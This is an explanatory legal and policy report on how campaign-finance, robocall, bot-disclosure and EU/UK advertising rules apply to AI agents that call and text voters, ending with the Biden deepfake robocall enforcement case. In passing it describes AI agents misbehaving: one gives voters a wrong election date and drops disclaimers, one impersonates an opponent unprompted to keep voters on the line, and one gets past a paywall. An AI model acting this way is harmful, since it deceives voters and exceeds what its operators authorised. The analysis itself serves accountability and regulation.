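A campaign that pays for its own message must say so in a disclaimer. If someone else pays and no candidate authorised the message, the disclaimer must give the payer's full name and an address, phone number or website, and must state that no candidate or candidate's committee authorised the message. Every disclaimer must be "clear and conspicuous".

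Text messages are the most common kind of AI outreach and the kind that these rules cover least clearly. The definition of a telephone bank refers to "telephone calls" and excludes email. A separate FEC definition, used to regulate party spending, includes text messages as a way of contacting voters "by telephone", and someone could argue that telephone banks should be read the same way. But in a 2002 advisory opinion for the company Target Wireless, the FEC put text messages in the same category as bumper stickers and pens, which are too small to carry a disclaimer conveniently. Phones then limited a text to 160 characters, so that reasoning is weak now that an AI agent can send several paragraphs, but the FEC has not withdrawn the opinion.

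For people outside political committees, the duty to say who paid for a call can depend on wording that nobody chose in advance. "Vote for Smith" is express advocacy, but "Smith has a plan for housing" may not be. An agent given the general goal of raising support might use either sentence or ask for a donation, and this could change whether the call needs a disclaimer. The operator might learn that a disclaimer was required only by reading the logs afterward.

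### Whether 3,000 different calls are similar

The FEC wrote its definition of "substantially similar" in 2002, when campaigns personalised messages by inserting details into a form letter. Communications are substantially similar if they use "substantially the same template or language" and differ only in "non-material respects", such as changes to fit the recipient's "name, occupation, or geographic location". The definition covers phone calls and mass mailings. The disclaimer rule uses the same phrase for emails but doesn't define it, so the phrase presumably has the same meaning there.

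A language model can tailor each call, so the California agent could talk to a nurse about hospital funding and to her neighbour about water rights without repeating a sentence. If the calls are not similar, they don't count as a telephone bank, and the campaign committee could make all 3,000 without an FEC disclaimer.

The best argument for counting the calls as similar is that the agent's instructions work like a phone bank's script. Volunteers improvise around a script, but few people would call each volunteer's version a separate kind of message. The agent's calls also share a voice, a candidate, a set of approved facts and probably an opening sentence. Under the definition, similar communications "include" those based on a common template, so communications without one may also qualify.

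The opposing argument is that a voter hears the words of a phone script but never hears an instruction such as "raise support among undecided voters". The FEC's examples of immaterial changes are also minor, and changing the reason for supporting a candidate seems much more significant than changing the name of a town. Courts tend to read unclear restrictions on political speech narrowly, which would favour the campaign.

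The outcome probably depends on how much the campaign scripted. Calls with a fixed opening and a short list of talking points look similar even if the model rephrases them, but calls that share only a goal may well not be similar. Still, the threshold is low enough that an agent making 3,000 calls would have trouble staying under it. If two calls count as similar when they make the same main argument, an agent with five or fewer arguments would use at least one of them in 600 or more calls. It would need at least six arguments to keep every group to 500 calls or fewer, and with exactly six, the calls would have to be evenly divided among them.

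This count can't be finished until the calls are over, but the disclaimer has to be given during each call. The fixed opening that would satisfy the FCC's identification rule could also solve this problem if it included a statement that the campaign paid for the call.

The similarity test shares a weakness with the definition of an autodialer, since both are less likely to apply the more closely an agent tailors its contacts. Voters have at least as much reason to want to know who is behind a message that software wrote specifically for them as who is behind a mass message.

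### An individual with no campaign

If the calls in part (c) of the California example expressly urge people to vote for a candidate, the money the private individual spends on them is an independent expenditure. The individual must report it to the FEC once their total for an election passes $250 in a calendar year. They must report spending of $10,000 or more within 48 hours and, in roughly the last 20 days before an election, spending of $1,000 or more within 24 hours.

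These thresholds rest on the assumption that reaching many voters costs a lot of money. At a dollar a call, a call centre staffed by people would charge $3,000 for 3,000 calls, enough to require a 24-hour report in the final weeks. If AI calls cost 30 cents each, including the model, the synthetic voice and the phone line, the same 3,000 calls would cost $900. The individual would pass $250 on the 834th call and have to file an ordinary report, but wouldn't reach the 24-hour threshold until the 3,334th. The public might therefore not see the report until after the election.

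Computing costs count if the person incurred them to influence the election. A bill for model use during the calls clearly counts. If the operator already had a monthly subscription for work, probably only the extra charges count, since the operator didn't buy the subscription for the election, but the FEC does not appear to have decided the point. Several people who pool more than $1,000 may also become a political committee, which has fuller reporting duties.

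The rules are different if the agent uses the internet instead of the phone. Since 2006, an exemption for unpaid online activity has kept an individual's unpaid work and use of computers and software from counting as an expenditure or a contribution. The eCFR lists blogging and "sending or forwarding electronic messages" as examples. The exemption applies even if the individual works with a candidate. It does not cover payments above a nominal fee for a public communication, such as an advertisement, or payments for an email list that a political committee ordered or received.

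The FEC designed this exemption for people who wrote about politics in their spare time. It also seems to cover an individual whose agent emails 3,000 or even 3 million voters, since a language model is software and the operator is unpaid. The rule that requires disclaimers on emails applies only to political committees. If the emails don't ask for money, this person would probably not have to include a disclaimer or file a report with the FEC. The TCPA does not cover email either, so a voter who was emailed the wrong election date might have no way to learn who sent it.

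An operator might argue that the exemption covers calls carried by internet phone services. That argument should fail when the calls amount to a telephone bank, because the exemption doesn't cover payment for a public communication. But if the agent made each call different enough to fail the similarity test, the calls would not be a telephone bank, and the operator would have a better claim that the cost was exempt.

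### Free and discounted AI

A vendor that gives a campaign a free or discounted service contributes the difference between its price and the "usual and normal charge", which is the commercial rate at the time. If a vendor normally charges $20,000 for an AI texting programme but charges a candidate $5,000, it has contributed $15,000. Federal law bans corporations from contributing to candidates, so an incorporated vendor would break the law by giving the discount, and a campaign would break it by knowingly accepting.

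Whether a campaign has received a contribution depends on the market price of the service, not what it costs to run. If a developer sells access to its model at a loss to every customer, a campaign that pays the standard price receives no contribution. The same is true of a campaign that uses a free version open to anyone. Free trials are harder to judge because the market is young and prices vary. A vendor that offers every new client a free month is probably safe, but one that offers it only to candidates of one party risks making a contribution.

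The FEC has sometimes allowed companies to give campaigns free services when they had a business reason to do so. In 2018 it allowed Microsoft to give campaigns extra account security at no additional charge, because the company had commercial reasons such as protecting its reputation. A developer might make the same argument for giving every candidate a tool that answers voters' questions about election dates. The argument would be much harder to make for a free agent that persuades people to vote for the candidate.

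Campaigns also can't treat donated AI as volunteering. The volunteer exemption covers services that an "individual" provides without pay, and software is not an individual. A person may spend unlimited unpaid hours phoning voters for a candidate, but if someone pays for software to do the same work at the candidate's request, the payment may count as a contribution.

### When an agent's reading becomes coordination

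Outside groups and individuals may spend as much as they like on independent messages. If they coordinate a message with a campaign, the spending counts as a contribution to that campaign. In 2026, an individual could contribute up to $3,500 per election to each candidate. Corporations may not contribute anything.

The eCFR's *What is a “coordinated communication”?* sets out a three-part test covering payment, content and conduct. Someone other than the campaign must have paid for the message, and it must be of a listed type, such as a public communication that expressly urges a vote. The conduct part covers dealings with the campaign, such as when the campaign requested the message or helped to choose its audience or timing.

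An operator's spending does not become coordinated just because its agent reads a candidate's website and builds messages from what it finds. Most of the conduct standards exclude information from publicly available sources, and the FEC treats a request posted on a public page as one made to everybody. Campaigns already use this allowance to publish hints for friendly groups about which voters to reach and what to tell them, a practice known as redboxing. An agent could check every page for such hints and change its calls within minutes, without any contact between people on the two sides. This would probably be legal, even though the two sides would appear to be working together.

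Copying a campaign's materials is riskier than reading them, because an outsider who pays to redistribute them generally makes a contribution, even without any contact with the campaign. A language model given a candidate's leaflet may reproduce whole passages without its operator noticing.

Private campaign information can create coordination, depending on how the operator gets it. If a campaign officer gives the operator an internal list of undecided voters, and the two discuss how to use it, the conduct part of the coordination test is easy to meet. If the agent gets into the campaign's files without permission, as Claude got past a paywall in Georgia, the operator may face other legal trouble, but the campaign has not cooperated with anyone.

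A shared vendor is the likeliest source of unplanned coordination. The rules cover a company that works for both a candidate and an outside group within 120 days, if it uses or passes on information about the candidate's plans or needs that is material to the group's message. Suppose a vendor's software detects from a candidate's text conversations that nurses in one suburb are wavering, then directs an outside group's agent to those nurses. The vendor has used the candidate's information, even if no employee saw it happen. Vendors can protect themselves with a firewall that keeps clients' data apart. An AI company's firewall would have to cover the agent's memory and any training on past conversations, as well as the staff. Two clients that use the same developer's model face less risk, as long as the model carries no information from one account to the other.

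A campaign's chatbot could also reply privately to an outsider's agent with something like "we need help reaching renters". Under the instrument rule, the reply would be the campaign's own statement and might count as a request. The FEC does not appear to have considered such a case.

These rules usually apply only if the message is a public communication, so the similarity test affects coordination too. In March 2024 the FEC told Texas Majority PAC, a political committee, that door-to-door canvassing is not a public communication and that the committee could plan its canvassing with campaigns without making a contribution. A group whose AI agent composed every call separately would have some basis for comparing the agent to a canvasser. If the FEC agreed, the group could spend unlimited amounts on AI outreach for a candidate and plan it with the candidate's staff.

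### The 2024 decision on fraudulent misrepresentation

The FEC has formally considered AI mainly in connection with deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio of real people. In July 2023, Public Citizen asked it to amend its rules on "fraudulent misrepresentation" to cover deliberately deceptive AI content. The statute behind those rules bars candidates and their employees or agents from falsely claiming to speak for another candidate or party on a matter that damages that candidate or party. It also bars anyone from falsely claiming to speak for a candidate or party to raise money.

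On 19 September 2024, the FEC declined to write an AI rule and adopted an interpretive rule instead, according to its *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence* (2024). The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Campaign Finance Policy* quotes the FEC's conclusion that the existing ban is "technology neutral" and applies to "AI-assisted media". Commissioners voted 3–1 against a new rule, with two abstentions, and 5–1 for the interpretation, according to *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI* by the AAPC, the trade association for political consultants.

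Lindenbaum and Broussard, who were and still are Democratic commissioners, called the decision "an important and bipartisan step" in *Statement on Interpretive Rule Regarding 52 USC 30124*. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen had said of the draft that the FEC was about to "punt on a simple request", in the group's *FEC’s Spineless ‘Compromise’ Proposal Leaves U.S. Elections Vulnerable*. He had a point about legal force, since the interpretive rule, by its own terms, does not bind the Commission or create any duties. But a binding rule could not have gone much further than the statute, which covers only a narrow kind of impersonation.

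The statute fits the California example poorly. The campaign's agent gives the wrong date in its own candidate's name, so it doesn't misrepresent whom it speaks for. In part (c), a private individual whose agent poses as the candidate's office falls outside the main ban, because that person is neither a candidate nor a candidate's employee or agent. The fundraising ban would apply only if the agent asked for money.

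#### What a person has to know

Many violations of campaign finance law require no proof of intent. If the model shortens its greeting and drops the disclaimer from 600 calls, the committee has broken the disclaimer rule even if nobody there knew. Higher civil penalties and criminal prosecution apply only to "knowing and willful" violations, and courts usually take "willful" to mean that the person knew the conduct was unlawful. Fraud likewise implies an intention to deceive.

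A candidate who instructs an agent to pose as the opponent's campaign meets that standard, even without reading a single message. The harder case is an agent that begins impersonating the opponent without being told to, perhaps because those calls keep people on the line longer. The FEC's interpretation establishes that AI can be a means of fraud, but it doesn't resolve cases where no person intended the fraud. Ayres and Balkin's reasonableness standard would cover those cases, as would Gervais and Nay's proposal to treat some AI conduct as intentional. Either would probably require Congress to change the statute, particularly for criminal cases, where courts are reluctant to presume a guilty mind.

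Until then, the campaign's liability would depend largely on when someone there found out, as with the higher damages for robocalls. For calls made before that, the campaign would probably face at most an ordinary civil claim, if the fraud ban applied to them at all.

### Nineteen months without a quorum

For most of the 2026 election cycle, the FEC could not have punished even a clear violation. It needs at least four commissioners to approve enforcement actions or issue advisory opinions, and it fell below that number in spring 2025. By 7 December 2026, it had only two commissioners, Broussard and Lindenbaum, and a backlog of more than 300 enforcement matters (Greenwood, 2026, *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*). About a third of the cases were close to the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties. Staff continued to publish spending reports and flag missing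 data.

The Senate was due to vote that evening on two Republican nominees, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, and Greenwood expected it to confirm them. The FEC would then have exactly four members. Major decisions need four votes, so all four would have to agree, and the agency has a long history of deadlock between the parties. The time limit gives the FEC until late 2031 to act on violations from the 2026 midterms, so the lapse delays those cases but doesn't end them.

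The loss of advisory opinions may have done more harm to honest campaigns. A vendor that wants to know whether its AI calls are "substantially similar" can normally ask the FEC, and a client that follows the answer in good faith is safe from penalties. No vendor could get an answer at any point while commercial AI texting was taking off. The FEC appears never to have issued an advisory opinion on AI agents. CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator* (2026) reports that Representatives Mike Lawler, a Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, asked the FEC for help on artificial intelligence in July 2026. The agency's two commissioners could not have adopted a rule.

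### Whether anyone was accountable in 2023

In *Who's Accountable for AI Usage in Digital Campaign Ads?* (2023), Schneier and Sanders wrote that the FEC faced the basic question of whether people are breaking the rules when an AI breaks them on their behalf. In the subtitle, they wrote that "right now" nobody was accountable. They argued that the danger came more from what political messages contained and how campaigns distributed them than from whether AI had produced them. They also expected AI to turn campaigning into a conversation with each voter.

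Schneier and Sanders based their case on a split between three agencies. The FEC dealt with campaign money and had a very narrow rule on misrepresentation. The FCC had wider powers over calls and texts but had done little about political spam. The Federal Trade Commission policed truth in advertising but largely left campaigns alone because of the First Amendment. Schneier and Sanders wanted Congress to draw clearer boundaries between the agencies and pay for more enforcement.

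"No one" was an overstatement even then, because a committee that paid for a public communication already had to put its name on it, even if AI wrote the words. Since 2023, the answer to their question has also become clearer. The FCC has ruled that its robocall restrictions cover AI voices, and the FEC has said that the ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applies whether or not AI is used. If the AI broke the rules in making the California campaign's 3,000 calls, the campaign would usually be responsible, though the vendor may be liable too.

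The essay was closer to the truth about content and enforcement. No federal campaign finance rule holds anyone responsible for an honest mistake about an election date, and the agency that enforces the disclaimer rule could not act during the midterms. The essay ended by insisting that there is a human behind every AI "who should be held accountable". There is such a person in part (c), but federal law may not require them to give their name if they send emails instead of making calls.

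They thought the most effective change would be a duty to disclose when a campaign is using interactive AI, and they wanted the FCC to oversee it. They wrote that a voter might find a chat with a campaign's bot useful, so long as she knew it was a bot. She cannot learn that from a federal disclaimer, because "Paid for by Smith for Congress" applies equally to texts from a volunteer and from a machine.

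## Rules on saying that a message comes from a bot, and whose it is

A voter who gets a text from an AI agent might want to know that no person is writing to her, so she can judge how far to trust the conversation. She might also want to know whose agent it is, so she has someone to complain to. A message can include either fact without the other. "I'm a virtual assistant with information about Tuesday's election" is a bot disclosure, a statement that the recipient is dealing with an AI system and not a person, but it doesn't identify whose assistant it is. A federal disclaimer such as "Paid for by Smith for Congress" identifies who paid for the message but doesn't disclose that it came from a bot. Ashley, the AI caller of 2023, gave both facts in its greeting.

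Most laws require a political message to disclose either that it comes from a bot or whose it is, but not both. American states that regulate political bots want voters to know that a bot is involved, while European and British rules on political advertising are mainly concerned with naming who is behind the message.

### State bot laws

Neither California's nor North Dakota's bot law requires campaigns to say in their first message if the recipient is talking to a virtual assistant, although NPR reported in July 2026 that campaigns in both states must do so. A cautious campaign would still include this disclosure in its first message.

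The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018) forbids people to use a bot online "with the intent to mislead the other person about its artificial identity", but only if they also mean to deceive that person about the content of the message in order to influence a vote or a sale. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. In the California example, nobody meant to give 400 voters the wrong date, so the campaign would probably have complied even if the agent had signed its messages with a human name.

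The law may not cover text messages, because it defines a bot as an "automated online account" and "online" as appearing on a public-facing website or application. That definition fits a fake social media profile much better than a text or a phone call. Since 2025, a separate California law, AB 2905, has required some automated calls to disclose an AI-generated voice, but it was written for prerecorded messages, which an agent that converses doesn't play.

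The California Assembly voted 77–2 for a bill to remove the intent requirement, but a Senate committee held it back in August 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025), and it does not appear to have moved since. Under the text in AGORA's *California AB 410* (2025), anyone using a bot to communicate autonomously would have had to ensure that it disclosed that it was a bot at first contact and answered truthfully when asked whether it was human. Each violation could have cost $1,000.

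North Dakota's law has no intent requirement, but it exempts text conversations, the most common form of AI outreach, however human the agent sounds. The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1167* (2025) requires a fixed statement, "THIS CONTENT GENERATED BY ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE", on political content that uses AI to "visually or audibly impersonate a human". It does not apply to content that uses AI solely to generate text. An AI-voiced call probably needs the statement, though a campaign could argue that a generic synthetic voice doesn't impersonate anyone in particular.

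New Jersey already has the rule that NPR said the state might soon adopt, at least for online bots. The New Jersey Legislature's *An Act concerning the use of bots under certain circumstances* (2019) requires anyone who uses an online bot to solicit support for a candidate, party or ballot question to disclose the bot at the outset. The legislature removed California's test of intent, which was in an earlier version of the bill, but kept a definition of "online" similar to California's, so the law may also miss ordinary texts.

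A pending bill, A4729, would close that gap. It would cover software that simulates human conversation in text or speech, whatever the channel, according to the law firm O'Toole Scrivo's *Proposed New Jersey Legislation Signals Expanding AI Compliance Obligations* (2026). The disclosure would have to come before any AI-generated information about voting or about a candidate's record, positions or qualifications. The bill went to the Assembly's Appropriations Committee on 11 May 2026, the latest action listed in LegiList's *A 4729* (2026).

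| Law | Who must disclose | What triggers the duty | Penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1001 | Whoever uses the bot | Online contact meant to hide the bot and to deceive about content, to influence a vote or sale | Up to $2,500 per violation, under the state's unfair competition law | In force since July 2019 |
| New Jersey's existing bot law | Whoever uses the bot | Online contact that seeks support for a candidate, party or ballot question, or advertises goods or property | $2,500, then $5,000, then $10,000 for each later offence | In force since July 2020 |
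| North Dakota HB 1167 | Not specified | Political content in which AI imitates a human's looks or voice | None in the bill itself | In force since August 2025 |
| New Jersey A4729 | The chatbot, which leaves open who pays | AI-generated information about voting or candidates | $6,000, then $12,000 for each later offence | Pending |

The laws in force largely leave open whether the vendor or the campaign is responsible. In California and New Jersey, the vendor, the campaign and the operator who starts the agent could all be said to "use" it. Both states exempt companies that merely provide service to online platforms, such as web hosts. This exemption does not clearly cover developers, but a developer that supplies a model to a vendor is probably not using the vendor's bot. The private individual in part (c) of the California example is as much a user as any campaign.

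Voters can do little to enforce these rules. California's law gives them no right to sue, as the law firm Perkins Coie pointed out in *I Am Robot* (2019), and New Jersey's penalties go to the state. A companion bill to A4729 would give customers more recourse than voters have. A business whose AI passed for a human would commit consumer fraud, and a customer who lost money could recover three times the loss.

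None of the four measures requires a bot to name its sponsor. An agent that opens with "I'm an AI assistant" complies fully with New Jersey's rule, even if it then gives a voter the wrong election date and never says who sponsors it.

### The European Union's rules on political advertising

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024) works the other way round. It has applied in full since 10 October 2025, and it gives separate duties to three parties:

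- The sponsor is the person or group at whose request or on whose behalf an advertisement appears. It must declare truthfully that the advertisement is political, supply the facts for the label and correct any errors it discovers.
- A provider of political advertising services prepares, places or delivers advertisements, normally for pay. It must ask the sponsor for the declaration, keep records about the sponsor and the money for seven years, and pass the information to the publisher.
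- The publisher is the provider that delivers the advertisement to people. It must label each one with the sponsor's name, the name of anyone who ultimately controls the sponsor, the election concerned and whether the sender targeted the recipients.

A company like Convos would be both provider and publisher, since it prepares and sends the messages, and its client would be the sponsor. Assigning these roles settles much of what American law leaves open to dispute. The client is responsible if it gives false details that lead the label to name the wrong sponsor, and the company is responsible if the label is missing. Fines can reach 6% of a sponsor's or provider's annual income or budget, or of its worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *New EU rules on transparency and targeting of political advertising*.

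The developer's position is less clear. The regulation doesn't cover "purely ancillary" services, and its preamble gives computer services as an example, provided they don't directly influence an advertisement's content. A company that rents out server space easily meets that condition, but a company whose model writes every sentence would find it harder to argue that it does, even though the company doesn't know what the model is writing for whom.

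The label must also lead to a longer notice that gives the amounts paid and links to official information on how to vote. That link would help a voter if an agent had given them the wrong date. Giving the wrong date would not itself breach the regulation, which does not govern the content of advertisements.

The label also doesn't have to say that a machine wrote the message. The regulation mentions AI only in connection with targeting and delivery. A sender that uses personal data to pick recipients online must tell them whether an AI system helped pick them, which groups the sender targeted, and why. A compliant message could therefore disclose that software chose the voter without disclosing that software was also talking to her.

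#### Whether one-to-one messages count

The regulation's definition of political advertising includes private conversations, because it covers a message spread "by any means" on behalf of a party or candidate and does not require a mass audience. But the preamble exempts messages and telephone calls from the labelling rules if "no political advertising service is involved". Whether an AI agent's messages must be labelled therefore depends on who runs the agent.

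If a campaign pays a vendor to text voters, the vendor is providing a service, so the labelling rules apply even if every conversation is different. This avoids the American problem of deciding whether 3,000 tailored calls are "substantially similar". If a party's own staff run the agent, the preamble treats the work as an in-house activity, so only the rules on targeting apply and the party has no duty under the regulation to label the messages. In a submission, the European civil rights group Liberties (2025) complained that the European Commission's draft guidance on in-house work was unclear. As AI agents get easier to set up, more parties may be able to do without a vendor, and the labelling rules won't apply to the messages of those that do.

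Political opinions that people express in a personal capacity are fully exempt. According to the preamble, whether an opinion counts as personal may depend on whether the person regularly campaigns and whether the message goes to an indefinite number of people. The exemption clearly covers someone who writes to ten friends. It probably doesn't cover someone whose agent writes to thousands of strangers, particularly if the agent chose the arguments, but no court appears to have considered this question.

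#### Targeting

The rules on targeting are a bigger obstacle to a self-directing agent than the rules on labels. A sender may use personal data to target online political advertising only if it collected the data from the person concerned and that person explicitly agreed to its use specifically for political advertising. The sender may never profile people using sensitive data, which under EU law includes political opinions.

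The California agent would meet none of these requirements. It finds numbers that voters never gave the campaign, it has no one's consent, and "undecided" is a guess about a person's political opinions. Even a reply-only agent working from a purchased voter file would struggle to comply. A party may still write to its members and subscribers using the details they gave it, provided it doesn't use their data to select some of them or to vary the message. That condition rules out much of what vendors sell, since their products are designed to tailor messages.

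These rules cover "online" advertising, which should include a message sent through an app such as WhatsApp, but it is unclear whether it includes an ordinary text message. This matters more now that Google and Meta have stopped carrying political advertisements in the EU instead of complying with the regulation, because campaigns that can't advertise on their platforms have more reason to message people directly.

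### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires bots to be disclosed, which the advertising rules do not. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required providers to design any AI system that interacts directly with people so that it tells them, no later than the start of the interaction, that they are dealing with AI. No disclosure is required where this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. For campaign texting, the provider will usually be the vendor, because it puts the system on the market under its own name.

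California penalises the person who uses a bot deceptively, while the EU AI Act requires the company that builds the bot to include the disclosure, regardless of intent. It would be odd to make the campaign alone responsible when the vendor controls the opening message and can write the disclosure once for all its clients. The maximum fine under the Act is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

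The Act also classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to influence how people vote or the outcome of an election. This excludes tools whose output voters never see directly, such as software that plans canvassers' routes. An agent that texts voters to win their support is clearly high-risk. The agent's provider must assess its risks, make it log its activity, design it so that people can oversee it, and register it in an EU database. The organisation using the agent must assign competent people to oversee it and keep the logs for at least six months.

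These duties would fill several of the gaps in American law. A campaign could no longer reduce its legal exposure by ignoring its logs, because the law would require it to supervise the agent. A campaign that adapted a general-purpose agent to persuade voters could also legally become the provider, with all of a provider's obligations, because it changed the system's purpose.

But the high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. France will elect a president before then. The Act also places no duties on people who use AI in a purely personal, non-professional activity. An unpaid individual who messages thousands of voters might claim that exemption, but it is unclear whether the claim would succeed.

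### Britain's promoter

British law has long required election leaflets to carry an imprint, a line naming who is behind them. The Elections Act 2022 extended this to digital material from November 2023. The imprint must give the name and address of the promoter (the person who causes the material to be published) and of anyone the promoter is acting for.

Whether someone "caused" publication is a useful test for AI agents because it doesn't depend on who wrote the words or pressed a button. The promoter has to be someone behind the software. If a vendor's agent publishes a post for a candidate, the promoter could be the vendor or the campaign official who ordered the work, and the imprint must also name the candidate if the post is on the candidate's behalf. If the imprint is missing, the promoter and the candidate both commit an offence. Each has a defence if the omission was beyond their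 control and they took all reasonable steps to prevent it. A campaign whose agent dropped the imprint would therefore have to show what it did to prevent that, not only that the AI left it out.

The imprint rule fits posts and advertisements better than conversations, since it applies to material made available to the public or a section of it. Unpaid material needs an imprint only if it comes from a party, a candidate or another listed type of campaigner, or from someone acting for them. A private individual's AI agent could post constantly about an election without an imprint, unless the individual paid to advertise the posts. Even when an imprint is required, it does not have to mention AI.

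### Identifiers for agents

A name typed into a message is easy to omit or fake. Alan Chan and co-authors, including Noam Kolt, proposed a more reliable way to identify the sender in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) and *IDs for AI Systems* (2024). Each running copy of an AI agent would carry an identifier that other people and programs can check. The identifier would lead to a record of information such as which model the agent uses, who deployed it and whether it has been involved in earlier incidents. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Chan and other co-authors add "identity binding", which ties the agent's actions to a person or company who can face legal action.

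For campaign texts, the vendor might register the agent before a run and name the sponsor and operator. The registrar would check their identities and issue an identifier with a cryptographic signature, a code that others can verify but can't forge. The agent would attach the identifier to every message, perhaps as a short link. A voter who followed the link would see that the sender is an AI agent, which committee it works for and where to complain. If the agent started giving out a wrong date, the registrar or the carrier could find the run responsible and stop it without cutting off the vendor's other clients.

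Carriers already require campaigns to register with The Campaign Registry, which provides part of this system. But voters can't see the entries, and campaigns don't have to disclose in them that an AI agent is writing the messages or who configured it. Extending that registry would be much easier than building a new one for every kind of agent.

#### Operators who want to hide

Someone who intends to deceive voters will not register, or will register under a false name. A voluntary identifier would not have caught the operator whose agent attacked Scott Shambaugh or the person who mass-produced fake news in Bangladesh.

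The proposal is more useful where some company can refuse unidentified traffic. Telephone carriers can, so a campaign that wants its texts delivered has a strong reason to register. Email providers could do something similar, though they would have to distinguish agents from people. Requiring everyone to prove they are human is a poor way to do this. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, support stronger proof of where messages come from, but warn that millions of people lack formal identity documents, that biometric checks threaten privacy and that criminals can hijack verified accounts. They would prioritize regulating the companies that sell manipulation as a service. The Istanbul company behind the Malaysian platform is one such company.

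Identifiers would do little against a determined individual with a freely downloadable model. They would be much more useful in the ordinary case, where a vendor and a campaign both acted openly and each says the other was in charge, because the registration would show who configured the agent and who had authority to stop it.

#### Anonymous political speech

American law protects the right to campaign without giving one's name. Ohio fined Margaret McIntyre $100 for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. In McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission (1995), the Supreme Court struck down the state's ban on anonymous campaign literature, holding that freedom of speech includes an author's decision to stay anonymous. The private individual in part (c) can make much the same argument, since they also act alone and spend their own money.

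The right to speak anonymously has limits. In Citizens United v. FEC (2010), eight of the nine justices upheld federal disclaimer and reporting rules for election advertising, because voters have an interest in knowing who is paying to persuade them. A rule requiring committees and their vendors to register their AI agents would probably survive on the same reasoning. Extending it to every individual would put it at much greater legal risk, although a court might treat someone whose software can reach millions of people overnight differently from someone handing out leaflets.

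A notice such as "this is an automated message" raises a smaller problem because it doesn't name the sender, but it still forces people to say something they would prefer not to. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* counts 31 states with laws on political deepfakes and reports that judges have blocked California's and Hawaii's on free speech grounds. Those laws restricted what people could publish, including satire, so they burdened speech more than a one-line notice does. Enforcing a bot disclosure rule can still threaten anonymity. Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo warned in *Regulating Bot Speech* (2019) that a person wrongly accused of being a bot may have to reveal who she is to prove otherwise.

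One compromise is to keep the operator's name sealed in the register unless a court orders its release. California courts already handle similar requests from people who want to sue anonymous internet users for defamation. In Krinsky v. Doe 6 (2008), a state appeals court required the plaintiff to produce enough evidence to support her claim before she could learn the defendant's name. Under that test, a person who got one of the 3,000 illegal calls could probably unseal the register, because robocall law gives her a claim worth at least $500. A voter who got the wrong election date might not be able to, because she would first have to show that her loss is one she can sue over.

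## Cases in which someone was held responsible

The cases that come closest to showing who is responsible for an AI agent's political calls involve two schemes planned entirely by people. In 2024, a consultant used a cloned voice of President Biden to discourage people from voting in New Hampshire. In 2020, two activists used ordinary recordings to frighten voters away from mail ballots. Swenson still used these cases as her examples of enforcement when she reported in October 2026 on the request to loosen the robocall rules.

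People chose the targets and the message in both schemes, so the cases apply to autonomous agents only by analogy. They are still useful because they involved the same chain of operator, vendor and carrier as outreach by agents, and because most of the evidence against the organisers concerned choices that an agent could now make for them.

### The fake Biden call, party by party

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of likely Democratic voters got a call in what sounded like Biden's voice. The voice urged them to "save your vote for the November election", although voting in a primary does not stop anyone from voting in November.

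The political consultant Steve Kramer organised the calls. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), he wrote the script, supplied the list of voters and set the time. He also told the calling firm to display the phone number of Kathy Sullivan, a former state Democratic chair who was helping to run a write-in campaign for Biden. Kramer had done other work for Dean Phillips, who was challenging Biden, but said the Phillips campaign knew nothing about the calls. As far as anyone has shown, the scheme had an operator but no sponsor, as in part (c) of the California example.

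The FCC fined Kramer $6 million under the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009, which bans knowingly displaying a misleading number with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. The firm had placed 9,581 calls. The FCC verified 3,000 of them, charged $1,000 for each, and doubled the total because the conduct was so serious. The law firm Cooley's *FCC: AI-Generated Robocalls Illegal Under the TCPA* points out that the false number was enough to make the calls illegal. The largest penalty in the case therefore did not depend on the AI voice.

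A New Orleans magician made the recording for $150, using software from the voice company ElevenLabs. Kramer said the magician did not know how he would use it. The League of Women Voters sued over the calls but did not sue the magician or ElevenLabs, and neither appears to have been penalized. ElevenLabs's position was much like that of a language model developer, since its software produced the voice but the company had no say in who would hear it.

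The calling firm, Voice Broadcasting, used the equipment of an affiliated company, Life Corporation. The League and three voters sued both companies, which argued that they had not initiated the calls and that Kramer alone was responsible for the content. A federal judge refused to dismiss the case in March 2025. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Order* (2025), Voice Broadcasting had suggested adding a sentence about how to opt out of future calls, which strongly implied that it knew what the message said. The judge also quoted an earlier ruling that a provider of dialling services "cannot blithely sit back and blame his customers".

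That ruling only let the claims go ahead, and the two firms settled in May 2025. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Consent Judgment* (2025) awards no damages but requires the firms to get a signed statement for every number a client wants to display and to have an employee listen to each recording before the calls go out. If the calls turn out to be threatening or to use a fake number, the firms must cancel the contract and report the client to the authorities.

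All 9,581 calls played the same recording, so listening to it once was enough to check them all. An AI agent that holds conversations has no prerecorded message to check, so a vendor of such agents that adopted this settlement's terms would need to keep checking after the calls began.

The last company in the chain, the carrier Lingo Telecom, put many of the calls onto the public phone network. American carriers attach digital ratings to calls to show how sure they are that the caller may use the number displayed. Lingo gave Kramer's calls the highest rating without establishing any link between the caller and Sullivan's number. The FCC proposed a $2 million fine, and in August 2024 Lingo agreed to pay $1 million and to check its customers more thoroughly.

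The FCC's complaint was that Lingo had vouched for a number it had not checked. Lingo said it "was not involved whatsoever in the production of these calls" (Fortune, 2024), and nobody has shown otherwise, but the complaint did not depend on who produced them. This is a good way to make a company in the middle of the chain responsible, because the duty was narrow, Lingo could have met it, and nobody had to prove what Lingo knew about the message.

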